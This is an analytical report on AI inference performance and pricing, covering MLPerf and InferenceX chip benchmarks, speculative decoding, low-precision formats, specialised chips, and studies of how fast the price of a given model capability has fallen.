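MLCommons chooses the models and the requests, and companies run them on their own machines. In the benchmark's main division, every company uses the same trained models. Companies may store the weights in fewer bits but may not retrain them, and their answers must reach a set share of the original model's accuracy, usually 99% or 99.9%. Other entrants review the results before publication, and an auditor checks a sample.

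Each model runs in several scenarios. In the offline scenario, all requests are available from the start and only throughput counts. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the system must meet limits on the time to first token and the time per output token. For Llama 2 70B, an old Meta model that remains popular with entrants, these limits are 2 seconds and 200 milliseconds, so a user may get as few as 5 tokens per second. A newer interactive scenario tightens the limits to 450 and 40 milliseconds, which raises that minimum to 25 tokens per second.

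Entrants gain nothing by beating the latency limits, so they increase the batch size until they only just meet them. An MLPerf score is therefore the throughput at roughly the slowest permitted speed, and a rise in the score doesn't measure a rise in serial speed. MLCommons (2025) reported that the best Llama 2 70B score had risen 3.3-fold in a year and the median had doubled. *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (insideHPC, 2025) reported that the best systems gained up to another 50% in the following six months.

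Scores also cover whole systems, which differ greatly in size. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports about 2.49 million tokens per second for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario, or about 8,600 per chip. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD chips took first place on the same model in the September 2026 round, while Nvidia's largest entries had 288 chips. Because the systems differed in size, that ranking is poor evidence about which company makes the better chip.

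### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis objects that fixed benchmarks soon become obsolete and that companies often submit software built for the test. It instead runs publicly available serving programs and repeats the tests as those programs change. For each combination of model, chip and software, it varies the number of simultaneous requests and plots throughput per chip against tokens per second per user. The outer edge of the plotted points is a measured speed-cost frontier.

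In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. The cost per token therefore rose about 30-fold, or an average of 2.7-fold for each doubling of speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, in which doubling the cost buys four times the speed, the cost per token would have risen about threefold.

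The same data can be used to check theoretical models. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted a model much like Erdil's to 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each pass took an extra 5 milliseconds. Erdil had assumed 75% for memory bandwidth, although Epoch AI's 30% also includes the time chips spend exchanging results. The 5-millisecond delay limits serial speed the most, because it holds each request to at most 200 passes per second, however fast the memory is.

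Repeating the tests matters because software can improve a chip's results within weeks. AMD's MI355X at first ran the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 20 tokens per second per chip and 2.4 per user. SemiAnalysis measured 2,256 per chip and 9.4 per user after 26 days of software work. Most of the 110-fold gain per chip reflects how badly the first version ran. On Nvidia's B200 chips, a new version of SGLang, a widely used serving program, raised DeepSeek R1's throughput from 508 to 907 tokens per second per chip.

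Early InferenceX tests used single requests, typically with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. In August 2026, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test based on coding agents, which send many requests in a row as a conversation grows. AgentX replays recorded sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens. Nearly all of each input repeats earlier turns, so a system's score depends heavily on how well it stores and reuses KV caches.

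### Results for successive chip generations

Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin chips. Its predecessors, the GB200 and GB300 racks, each hold 72 Blackwell-generation chips. Estimates of Rubin's lead over the GB300 range from twofold to thirtyfold, depending on the test and the serving speed at which the racks are compared.

| Test | Speed per user | Rubin's throughput relative to GB300 |
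|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, single requests (July 2026) | up to 100 tokens/s | about 2× per megawatt |
| Same test | about 200 tokens/s | about 4× per megawatt |
| Same test | 300 tokens/s | 5.4× per megawatt |
| Kimi K3, agent sessions (November 2026) | at least 50 tokens/s | 11× per kilowatt |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX (August 2026) | 160 tokens/s | up to 30× per megawatt |

The July figures come from Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. They ran the Blackwell tests themselves but had not verified the Rubin results, which the cloud company CoreWeave obtained on a pre-production rack. Rubin's lead looks largest at 300 tokens per second because the GB300 is at the very end of its range there and produces little per chip. HardverFokusz.hu reports that a 72-chip Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300 in the September MLPerf round, close to the twofold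 lead at ordinary speeds.

The highest speeds improved much less than throughput did. The GB200 could not serve DeepSeek R1 at 300 tokens per second per user, the GB300 barely could, and Rubin still worked at 350. As a rough estimate, if the GB300's frontier has the average slope of the InferenceX example above, an operator could trade a twofold gain in throughput at a fixed speed for about 60% more speed at the same power per token. That is more than the 25% per generation that Erdil modelled, but far less than the multiples in chip announcements.

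Rubin's advantage also shrinks when the comparison includes hardware prices. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the full cost of ownership at $3.57 per chip-hour for Rubin, $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. At up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds as much as the GB200's. CoreWeave's chart showed Rubin with a tenfold lead over the GB200 per megawatt at 150 tokens per second, but the GB200 results were from 2025 and used software that was a year out of date.

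The last two rows of the table are Nvidia's figures. The elevenfold lead in tokens per second per kilowatt comes from MLPerf Endpoints, a new MLCommons test of agent sessions. Nvidia (2026) published the details of both runs. Thirty-two Rubin chips handled 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens per second on 100.9 kilowatts, while 48 GB300 chips handled 48 requests at once and produced 2,210 tokens per second on 60 kilowatts. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet the Rubin one.

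The gap in these runs is 28-fold per chip. Ibarra and colleagues say Rubin has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the GB300's chips and twice the 4-bit arithmetic speed, so the gap is hard to attribute to hardware. The GB300 chips were handling only one request each, which suggests either that they were near the limit of their range or that their software was poorly suited to the test. At the 90th percentile, Rubin users waited 4.7 seconds for a response to begin, compared with 2.3 seconds for GB300 users. Nvidia published its thirtyfold figure while SemiAnalysis' review of it was still pending.

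(A 2.8-fold increase puts Rubin's memory bandwidth at about 22 terabytes per second, above the 16 in Ma and Patterson's table. By the cube-root rule, that would raise the predicted speed gain since the H100 from 26% to about 33% per generation.)

Comparisons between Blackwell and the older Hopper generation also depend on the speed per user. On the open model MiniMax M2.5, SemiAnalysis found that a B200 (Blackwell) with 4-bit weights produced 4.0 times as many tokens per dollar as an H100 (Hopper) with 8-bit weights at 22 tokens per second per user, and 8.2 times as many at 110.

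One InferenceX test comes close to isolating the effect of linking more chips. The GB200 rack and an ordinary B200 server use the same generation of chip, but the rack's fast links connect 72 chips, while the server's connect eight. With DeepSeek R1 at 125 tokens per second per user, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as much output per chip because it could spread the model's experts over 32 chips instead of eight. This result fits the theoretical case for larger groups of chips, but it doesn't hold for every model. On the newer MiniMax M3, the eight-chip servers performed better because the software that assigns requests to chips in the rack had become a bottleneck.

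### Speculative decoding

Many of these tests use speculative decoding, which lets a model produce several tokens per pass. It exploits the fact that a model can check several tokens at once, just as it reads a prompt, even though it can write only one at a time. One round works as follows:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next g tokens one by one, recording the probability q it gave to each.
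2. The large model processes all g tokens in one forward pass, which gives its own probability p for each.
3. Starting with the first, the system accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q). It always accepts a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the draft model did.
4. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, giving each possible token a chance proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts the whole draft, it takes one more token from the large model's probabilities for the next position, which the same pass has already produced.

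The acceptance rule gives every possible text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. Suppose the next word can only be "red" or "blue". The draft model gives "red" a probability of 60% and "blue" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The system accepts half of the draft model's "red" proposals, so "red" comes out 30% of the time. It accepts every "blue" proposal (40%) and replaces each rejected "red" with "blue" (30%), so "blue" comes out 70% of the time.

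In general, a token comes out as an accepted draft with probability min(p, q) and as a replacement with probability max(0, p − q). These two probabilities always add up to p, so a poor draft model wastes time but does not change the quality of the answer.

Let a be the chance that the system accepts a drafted token, and assume it is the same at every position. Each pass yields one token for certain, a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on:

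expected tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and g = 4, this is (1 − 0.328) / 0.2, or about 3.4 tokens. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises this to 4.3, and no draft length can give more than 5. With a = 0.6, a four-token draft yields 2.3. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, four draft tokens add 20% to the time per pass, and the speedup at a = 0.8 falls from 3.4 times to 2.8 times.

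Measured gains are of this size. According to Nvidia figures reported by Tech Edition (2025), a draft model made for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b tripled throughput to 30,000 tokens per second per chip, with each user receiving 100 tokens per second. Epoch AI likewise estimates that the best current methods roughly triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size. It estimates a gain of only 1.6 to 2 times in total throughput, because drafting does not speed up prefill.

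The gain from speculative decoding depends on spare arithmetic capacity. With a four-token draft, each request puts five tokens into every pass, which lowers the H100's critical batch size in the simplest model from 303 to about 61. In larger batches, checking rejected drafts takes arithmetic capacity away from other users, so speculative decoding helps most when batches are small and speeds are high. Unlike faster memory, it also spreads the fixed delay of each pass over several tokens.

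### Low-precision weights

Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the data the chip has to read to about a quarter. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit formats divide the weights into small groups and store a scaling factor for each group. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses groups of 16 weights. Blackwell chips can calculate directly in NVFP4, which is faster than first converting the weights to a wider format.

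Two InferenceX comparisons suggest that the NVFP4 format accounts for most of the savings from moving from Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip, to the B200. On Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, the B200 with NVFP4 was 2.7 to 2.95 times cheaper per token than the H200 with INT4, an older 4-bit format. It was also 2.45 to 2.74 times cheaper than the B200 with INT4, so the chip itself contributed a gain of only about 10%. Both formats use 4 bits, so most of the gain from NVFP4 must come from faster arithmetic rather than from reading less data.

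The gains split similarly for the open model GLM-5. At 8 bits, the B200 produced about 1.2 times as many tokens per dollar as the H200. Switching to NVFP4 and a faster attention program multiplied the B200's tokens per dollar by another 2.4 to 3.0.

Unlike speculative decoding, lower precision changes the model's answers. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) tested GLM-5.2 on AgentX and found that Google's TPUv7 was the cheapest chip at 8 bits. At speeds between 60 and 300 tokens per second per user, it produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips were cheaper still with NVFP4, but this made the model somewhat less accurate.

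Rubin extends the idea with a format that stores a 3-bit code for each weight. The code selects one of eight values from a table shared by 512 weights, which brings the total, including the table, to 3.125 bits per weight. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 would shrink from about 1,488 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format to 1,094, and fit on four Rubin chips instead of six. The effect on accuracy will depend on how well engineers choose the table values.

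### Separate machines for prefill and decode

When prefill and decode share a chip, a long new prompt can delay the next token for the other users on that chip. Cutting prompts into chunks reduces the delay. Operators can also run the two phases on separate groups of chips. The first group processes the prompts and sends the KV caches over the network to the second, which generates the answers. The operator can then choose the number of chips, batch size and software separately for each group.

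Moving the cache often takes little time. For each token, DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The cache for a 100,000-token prompt is therefore about 7 gigabytes, which one of an H100 server's network cards could send in about a seventh of a second.

Published tests of running prefill and decode on separate chips usually change something else too, so the effect of the split is hard to measure. In one comparison, both the GB200 and the GB300 ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the split. The GB300's extra memory allowed more chips in each group, and SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput. In the middle of the speed range, the GB300 produced 2.31 times as many tokens per dollar, even though each chip cost 20% more. According to Epoch AI's figures, the two racks have the same total memory bandwidth, but the GB300 has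 about 50% more memory and arithmetic speed. Some of the gain beyond 50% therefore probably comes from the larger groups.

Splitting the phases also makes it easier to count chips inconsistently. InferenceX had been dividing output by the power of the decode chips alone, while CoreWeave's Rubin figures included the prefill chips. Ibarra and colleagues had to recalculate their own results before comparing the two.

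### Chips built for high serial speed

Ordinary graphics chips (GPUs), such as Nvidia's, fall far short of the speed their memory should allow. SemiAnalysis calculates that a single request to GLM-5 requires reading about 21 gigabytes of weights per token at 4 bits. Eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second, enough for about 3,000 tokens per second. Before August 2026, the best InferenceX result with 8,000-token prompts was 181 tokens per second, and that was on a GB300 rack. The GPUs spend most of their time starting, stopping and coordinating thousands of small programs in every pass through the model.

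Software called TileRT removes much of this overhead by compiling the whole decode phase into one program that stays on the chips. On eight B200s with 8-bit weights, it reached 340 tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts and 494 with 1,000-token ones, but it serves only one request at a time. At the $1.84 per chip-hour that Ibarra and colleagues estimate for the similar GB200, serving one user at 340 tokens per second would cost about $12 per million tokens, even with no idle time.

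Specialised chips are designed to reduce the same delays in hardware. Those from Groq and Cerebras also avoid reading weights from separate memory chips by keeping them in memory on the processor. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with about 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and a bandwidth of 21 petabytes per second, over 300 times that of the eight B200s. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the essayist Gwern, cites a Cerebras demonstration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model running at 1,500 tokens per second.

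At that speed, each token takes 667 microseconds. Reading 140 gigabytes of 16-bit weights at 21 petabytes per second would take about 7 microseconds, so memory bandwidth is no longer the limit. Most of the time must be spent passing data through 80 layers in sequence, so much faster on-chip memory would hardly raise the speed.

These chips gain speed but hold less data, because on-chip memory takes up far more silicon per byte than the stacked memory beside a GPU. At 16 bits, the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model would fill more than three Cerebras wafers, not counting KV caches. Kimi K3 would need 34 wafers even at 4 bits, compared with six Rubin chips. Groq's first chips held only about 230 megabytes each, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would need about 300 of them.

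Independent tests of these machines are scarce. Nvidia now sells a rack called the Groq 3 LPX. Tech Jacks Solutions reports Nvidia's claim that the platform sustains 400 tokens per second per user on trillion-parameter models, and notes that nobody has independently tested it. In November 2026, Shan and colleagues listed TPUs, Rubin, AMD's chips and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip as part of InferenceX, and said SambaNova's chips would follow. They did not list Cerebras.

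The start-up Taalas goes further by building a model's weights into the chip's circuits. The chip then has no weights to load and can do each multiplication where the weight is stored, though it still needs ordinary memory for the KV cache. But apart from small adjustments, the chip can run only the model it was made for, so each new model needs new chips, and a large model needs many. Such a chip could suit a small model that stays useful for years, but it's a risky purchase when companies replace their leading models every few months.

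SemiAnalysis sees a milder version of this risk in all specialised chips. An operator can move GPUs between prefill, cheap bulk service and fast service as demand changes, but speed-optimised machines sit idle if too few customers pay for speed. Xiaomi and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, already use TileRT to serve fast versions of their models on ordinary GPUs. But TileRT has a similar weakness, because engineers have to adapt it to each new architecture. By August 2026 its public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

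### Test conditions and ordinary service

Vendors put far more work into tuning for a benchmark than most customers could. Shan and colleagues report that after Google's TPUv7 beat Nvidia's GB300 on an AgentX test of the open model Qwen3.5, Nvidia had engineers and groups of AI agents work late nights and weekends on a new entry. The TPU still produced 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's first new entry across most speeds. Shan and colleagues expect that Nvidia could regain a slight lead with more work, so the ranking may partly reflect which company tuned its software last.

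Companies also choose which benchmarks to enter and which models to test. Google did not enter the spring 2026 MLPerf round (Kim, *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*). CoreWeave tested Rubin on DeepSeek R1, which few people still used by July 2026. That choice probably understated Rubin's lead, since Ibarra and colleagues expect its larger and faster memory to help more with bigger models and longer texts.

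Test operators keep the machine fully supplied with requests, so their results leave out the cost of idle time. Artificial Analysis designed AgentPerf to measure how many users one system can serve at 30, 100 or 300 tokens per second without exceeding a set wait for the first token, which is closer to what a provider needs to know.

Customers also may not get the same model that the testers ran. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 public services for six open models with copies that the company ran itself. Twenty-four of the services scored significantly lower on tests of tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long texts. Possible causes include reduced precision, limits on answer length and software bugs. A provider whose service looks unusually fast or cheap for a given chip may have made the model slightly worse.

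## Posted prices for a fixed level of performance

Chip tests compare machines running the same model, whereas studies of price at fixed performance track the price of reaching a given test score as the model, chips, software and seller's profit margin change. Estimates of how fast this price falls range from about 40% to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers chose to count different things. The two most thorough recent studies found that the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score fell roughly 5-fold to 13-fold a year.

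### The cheapest model above a threshold

A typical study starts with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, and a score on it. The researchers find the cheapest model that reached the score at each date and fit an exponential curve to those prices:

price after t years = starting price / g^t

A g of 10 means that the price falls tenfold, or by 90%, each year.

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, made an early estimate of this kind for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The benchmark was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Appenzeller took old price lists from the Internet Archive, averaged the input and output prices, and considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only model that scored at least 42 out of 100, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B reached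 the same score for 6 cents per million tokens, a thousandfold drop, or tenfold a year. At a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about twelvefold a year.

Speed should have changed far less than price, which fell by a factor of a thousand. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion, so Erdil's square-root rule predicts that the smaller model generates text only seven or eight times as fast on the same chips.

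In March 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks. It set each threshold at the score of a well-known model and tracked the price from that model's release. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, it found a fall of 40-fold a year. Six models set the price over that period:

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Price per million tokens | Score |
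|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell 312-fold in the 21 months between the first row and the last, or about 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is higher because it comes from a fitted line, which doesn't have to pass through the first and last prices. That line starts at $53 and ends at 8 cents.

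A slightly different threshold could have changed the result substantially. Claude 3 Haiku scored exactly 33%, the same as GPT-4, and its release cut the price of that performance twelvefold within a week. At a threshold of 34%, the model would not have counted. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 33% has a standard error of about three points, and guessing alone gives 25%.

The 900-fold figure appears to come from GPT-4o's level on the same test. The price of that level fell 62-fold, from $7.50 to 12 cents, in the seven months to December 2024. A curve through the four models involved gives a fall of roughly 900-fold when extrapolated to a full year. The slowest fall in Epoch AI's results was 9-fold, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, measured over 18 months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

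### Counting every token in the test

A price per million tokens leaves out how many tokens a model needs, which matters a great deal for reasoning models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplies each model's token counts, taken from Epoch AI's test records, by the lowest prices on Artificial Analysis at the time. The study appeared in November 2025 and was revised in March 2026.

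Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The smallest has 21 prices for 19 models and covers SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. The third benchmark, AIME, consists of practice problems for a mathematics competition. For each one, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the equation

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

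where t is time in years and logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in cost at a constant score, and the annual fall is a factor of e^(−β₂).

The main results cover only the price-performance leaders, meaning models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table gives the factor by which prices fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals.

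| Benchmark | Leaders | Leaders with open weights | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with a level or even rising price for software repair.

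When the GPQA results are split by score, the price of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. In the band between 40% and 60%, one sudden price drop among closed models dominated the trend. Open models showed no similar drop, which suggests that a company cut its margin.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's: they counted tokens, they started a year or more later, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The first reason is probably the weakest for the early years, because Epoch AI reported, in a passage quoted by the blog Simian Words, that the cost of its own evaluations had fallen about as fast as prices per token.

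With more recent reasoning models, the price per token can rise even as the cost of reaching a given score falls. In an example from Epoch AI, scoring 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold because each token cost nearly three times as much. That is equivalent to about a fivefold fall over a full year, the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found.

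### Hardware, algorithms and competition

To find out why prices fell, Gundlach and colleagues compared open and closed models. They assumed that open models are priced close to cost, so falls in those prices should reflect technical progress, and any extra fall in closed models' prices should reflect shrinking profit margins. For hardware, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. They attributed the remaining fall to algorithms.

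| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall, all leaders | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Algorithms (the remainder) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The factors multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. The competition row is the rate for all leading models divided by the rate for open ones.

The figure of about 3 for algorithms is similar on both benchmarks, but its confidence intervals are wide, from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. The intervals for open models and for all leaders overlap too much to establish any effect of competition.

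The hardware figure also needs a small correction. Epoch AI's estimate is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, and a 30% improvement cuts the cost of the same computation by 23%, not 30%. The corrected factors are 1.3 for hardware and about 3.6 for algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress as a reduction in the number of operations that a task needs, but the remainder after subtracting hardware prices contains much more than that. It includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs, distillation (in which a small model learns from a large one's answers), and better serving programs, which get more tokens from the same operations. Low-precision arithmetic is hard to assign to either hardware or the remainder. In the InferenceX tests, most of the saving from moving to Nvidia's B200 came from its 4-bit format, which needs both a new chip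 and new software.

The mix of causes matters because some can keep lowering prices for a long time and others can't. Appenzeller's list includes cheaper chips, smaller models trained on more text, better fine-tuning, leaner software, lower precision and competition between hosts of open models. Appenzeller estimates that going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights made inference at least four times as efficient, but there are few bits left to remove. Competition between hosts can lower prices only until their margins are gone, since they can't sell at a loss for long. If those margins were still shrinking in 2024 and 2025, they also account for part of the fall in open-model prices, and Gundlach and colleagues' method would attribute that part to algorithms.

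The estimate also depends on looking only at the leaders. Across all open models in the GPQA sample, the price at a given score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than the hardware saving alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the other models had other aims, such as low latency or skills that these benchmarks don't cover. This may be right, but a model becomes a leader by being unusually cheap or unusually good, so a trend among leaders doesn't describe the typical model.

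### The rising price of the best models

In the same data, the cost of using the best model went up. For each benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of running the test on whichever model held the record. That cost rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, though each trend is based on only five to seven record holders.

The price of a fixed level of performance can fall while the price of the best available performance rises. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of inference prices falling tenfold while the next gain in performance takes a hundred times as much inference. Matching the old performance then costs a tenth as much as before, and getting the new performance costs ten times as much. As an extreme case, they report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

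Token prices for the leading models have changed little since 2021, so the increase comes mainly from longer answers. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens at launch. Appenzeller noted that o1, OpenAI's leading model in late 2024, cost the same for output, and GPT-6 Astra cost $50 in September 2026. The range of prices below the leading models has widened greatly. Willison's price comparison of 22 September 2026 lists OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million tokens for input and 50 cents for output, a hundredth of Astra's prices.

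Higher spending therefore explains some of the apparent technical progress. Among the price-performance leaders, GPQA scores rose by 1.30 logits a year, enough to take a model from 50% to 79%. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, scores rose by 0.68 logits a year, or from 50% to 66%. Controlling for cost made much less difference on the other two benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the skills tested by those benchmarks gained more from reinforcement learning, which improves a model at a task without directly raising the cost of running it.

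### The cost of one question

Most recent models let the buyer choose how long they reason before answering, so one model can offer many combinations of cost and score. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, therefore tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score across models, reasoning settings and limits on answer length. It uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

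Since 2023, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by an average of 47% per quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a 13-fold fall. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) breaks the average down by subject and by how long ago a model first reached that level of performance.

| Group | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
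|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Scores that a model has just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| Scores that a model reached two years earlier | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The slowdown with age is the most useful of these results. If the rate declines steadily from the fourth row to the fifth, the price of a new level falls about 350-fold in its first two years and then less than fivefold in the third. Epoch AI's older data for GPT-3's level on MMLU show a similar pattern. The price fell 300-fold between November 2021 and December 2023, from $60 to 20 cents, but only to 7 cents over the next ten months, a rate of 3.5-fold a year.

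Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a given level of performance can charge a premium, and that competitors then drive the price down quickly. There may also be a technical reason, because once a 3-billion-parameter model can match GPT-3, developers have little room to make it smaller.

The age effect also helps explain the earlier results, because the 31-fold fall in Gundlach and colleagues' top band and the 900-fold rate in Epoch AI's first study were both for performance levels that were new at the time.

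One of Roodman and Bye's examples contains a mistake. They write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025 and that it could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, which they count as a 725-fold fall. Epoch AI's own table of models dates o3 to 16 April 2025. The January date fits o3-mini, a smaller model, so the example is probably about o3-mini. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the example with o3's name. If the example is used to estimate a trend, the price fell about 80-fold a year counting from January 2025, or about 170-fold a year counting from April. The 13-fold average doesn't depend on this one pair of models.

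Some of the savings in Luna's result come from using few output tokens. Willison lists GPT-5.6 Luna at $1.20 per million output tokens in September 2026. At that price, $0.0004 buys at most about 330 tokens, so the model must have answered PhD-level science questions with very little written reasoning.

Roodman and Bye also describe the 13-fold rate as a trend of the past five years, though the benchmark measurements cover only about three. They say the evidence for the earlier years is coarser.

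CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from August 2026, applies the same approach to Artificial Analysis' overall score, a third of which comes from multi-step agent work. The lowest cost per task at one level fell from $1.22 in February to 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. The post's estimate for a typical level is a fall of about 30-fold over a full year. Again, the level with the 56-fold fall was new, since no model had reached it a year earlier.

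### A price index for the whole market

Tracking the cheapest model shows how prices change for a buyer who needs a certain score and will switch suppliers to get it. Official statisticians want to measure price changes across the market, and they have two main methods. A matched-model index compares each product's price only with its own price the month before. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality across all the products on sale, then measures how the price of a fixed level of quality changes.

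Suppose that in January, model A scores 60 and costs $10, and model B scores 50 and costs $2. In June, model C is released with a score of 60 and a price of $2, while A and B stay the same. The lowest price for a score of 60 has fallen by 80%. A matched-model index shows no change. A simple hedonic index shows a fall of only 37%, because A is still listed at $10.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculated both kinds of index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. To measure quality, Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 782 models. The hedonic equation is

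ln(price) = α + β × capability + month effect

and the changes in the month effect give the index. Zhu refits the equation for each 13-month window, because the value that the market puts on capability changes over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The matched-model index fell by only 7% a year. (The first version of the paper, from August 2026, gave 52% and about 10%. Zhu dropped the final month after finding that much of its apparent fall came from a change in the source of the prices.)

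The whole decline comes from better models. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but Zhu values the gain in their average capability at 0.58 a year, which leaves a net fall of 0.51. Companies tend to sell a new and better model at about the price of the old one, and they seldom change a model's price after release, so a matched-model index misses most of the improvement. This matters in practice because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in its consumer price index.

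The decline was also uneven. Half of it happened in two months, February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. CatalystNeuro found its 56-fold drop over nearly the same months, using data from the same source, Artificial Analysis. CatalystNeuro followed the lowest cost per task at one new performance level, while Zhu averaged the price per token over every model on sale, including expensive ones that few careful buyers would choose for that level of work.

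Zhu's figures for the cheapest models are also low. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37% a year. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 57%, or 2.3-fold, which is far less than 13-fold. Neither level was new, since Zhu estimates that 14 models had already passed the lower one at the start and 7 had passed the higher one. A price per token also excludes the savings from shorter reasoning.

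Zhu's average gives every listing the same weight, however few people use it. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu also calculated the index with each model weighted by its share of tokens. It fell about 21-fold a year with the weights and about 7-fold without them. The sample is small and comes from customers of one marketplace, OpenRouter, who can switch models easily. Still, the result suggests that an unweighted index understates how fast prices fell for the models people use.

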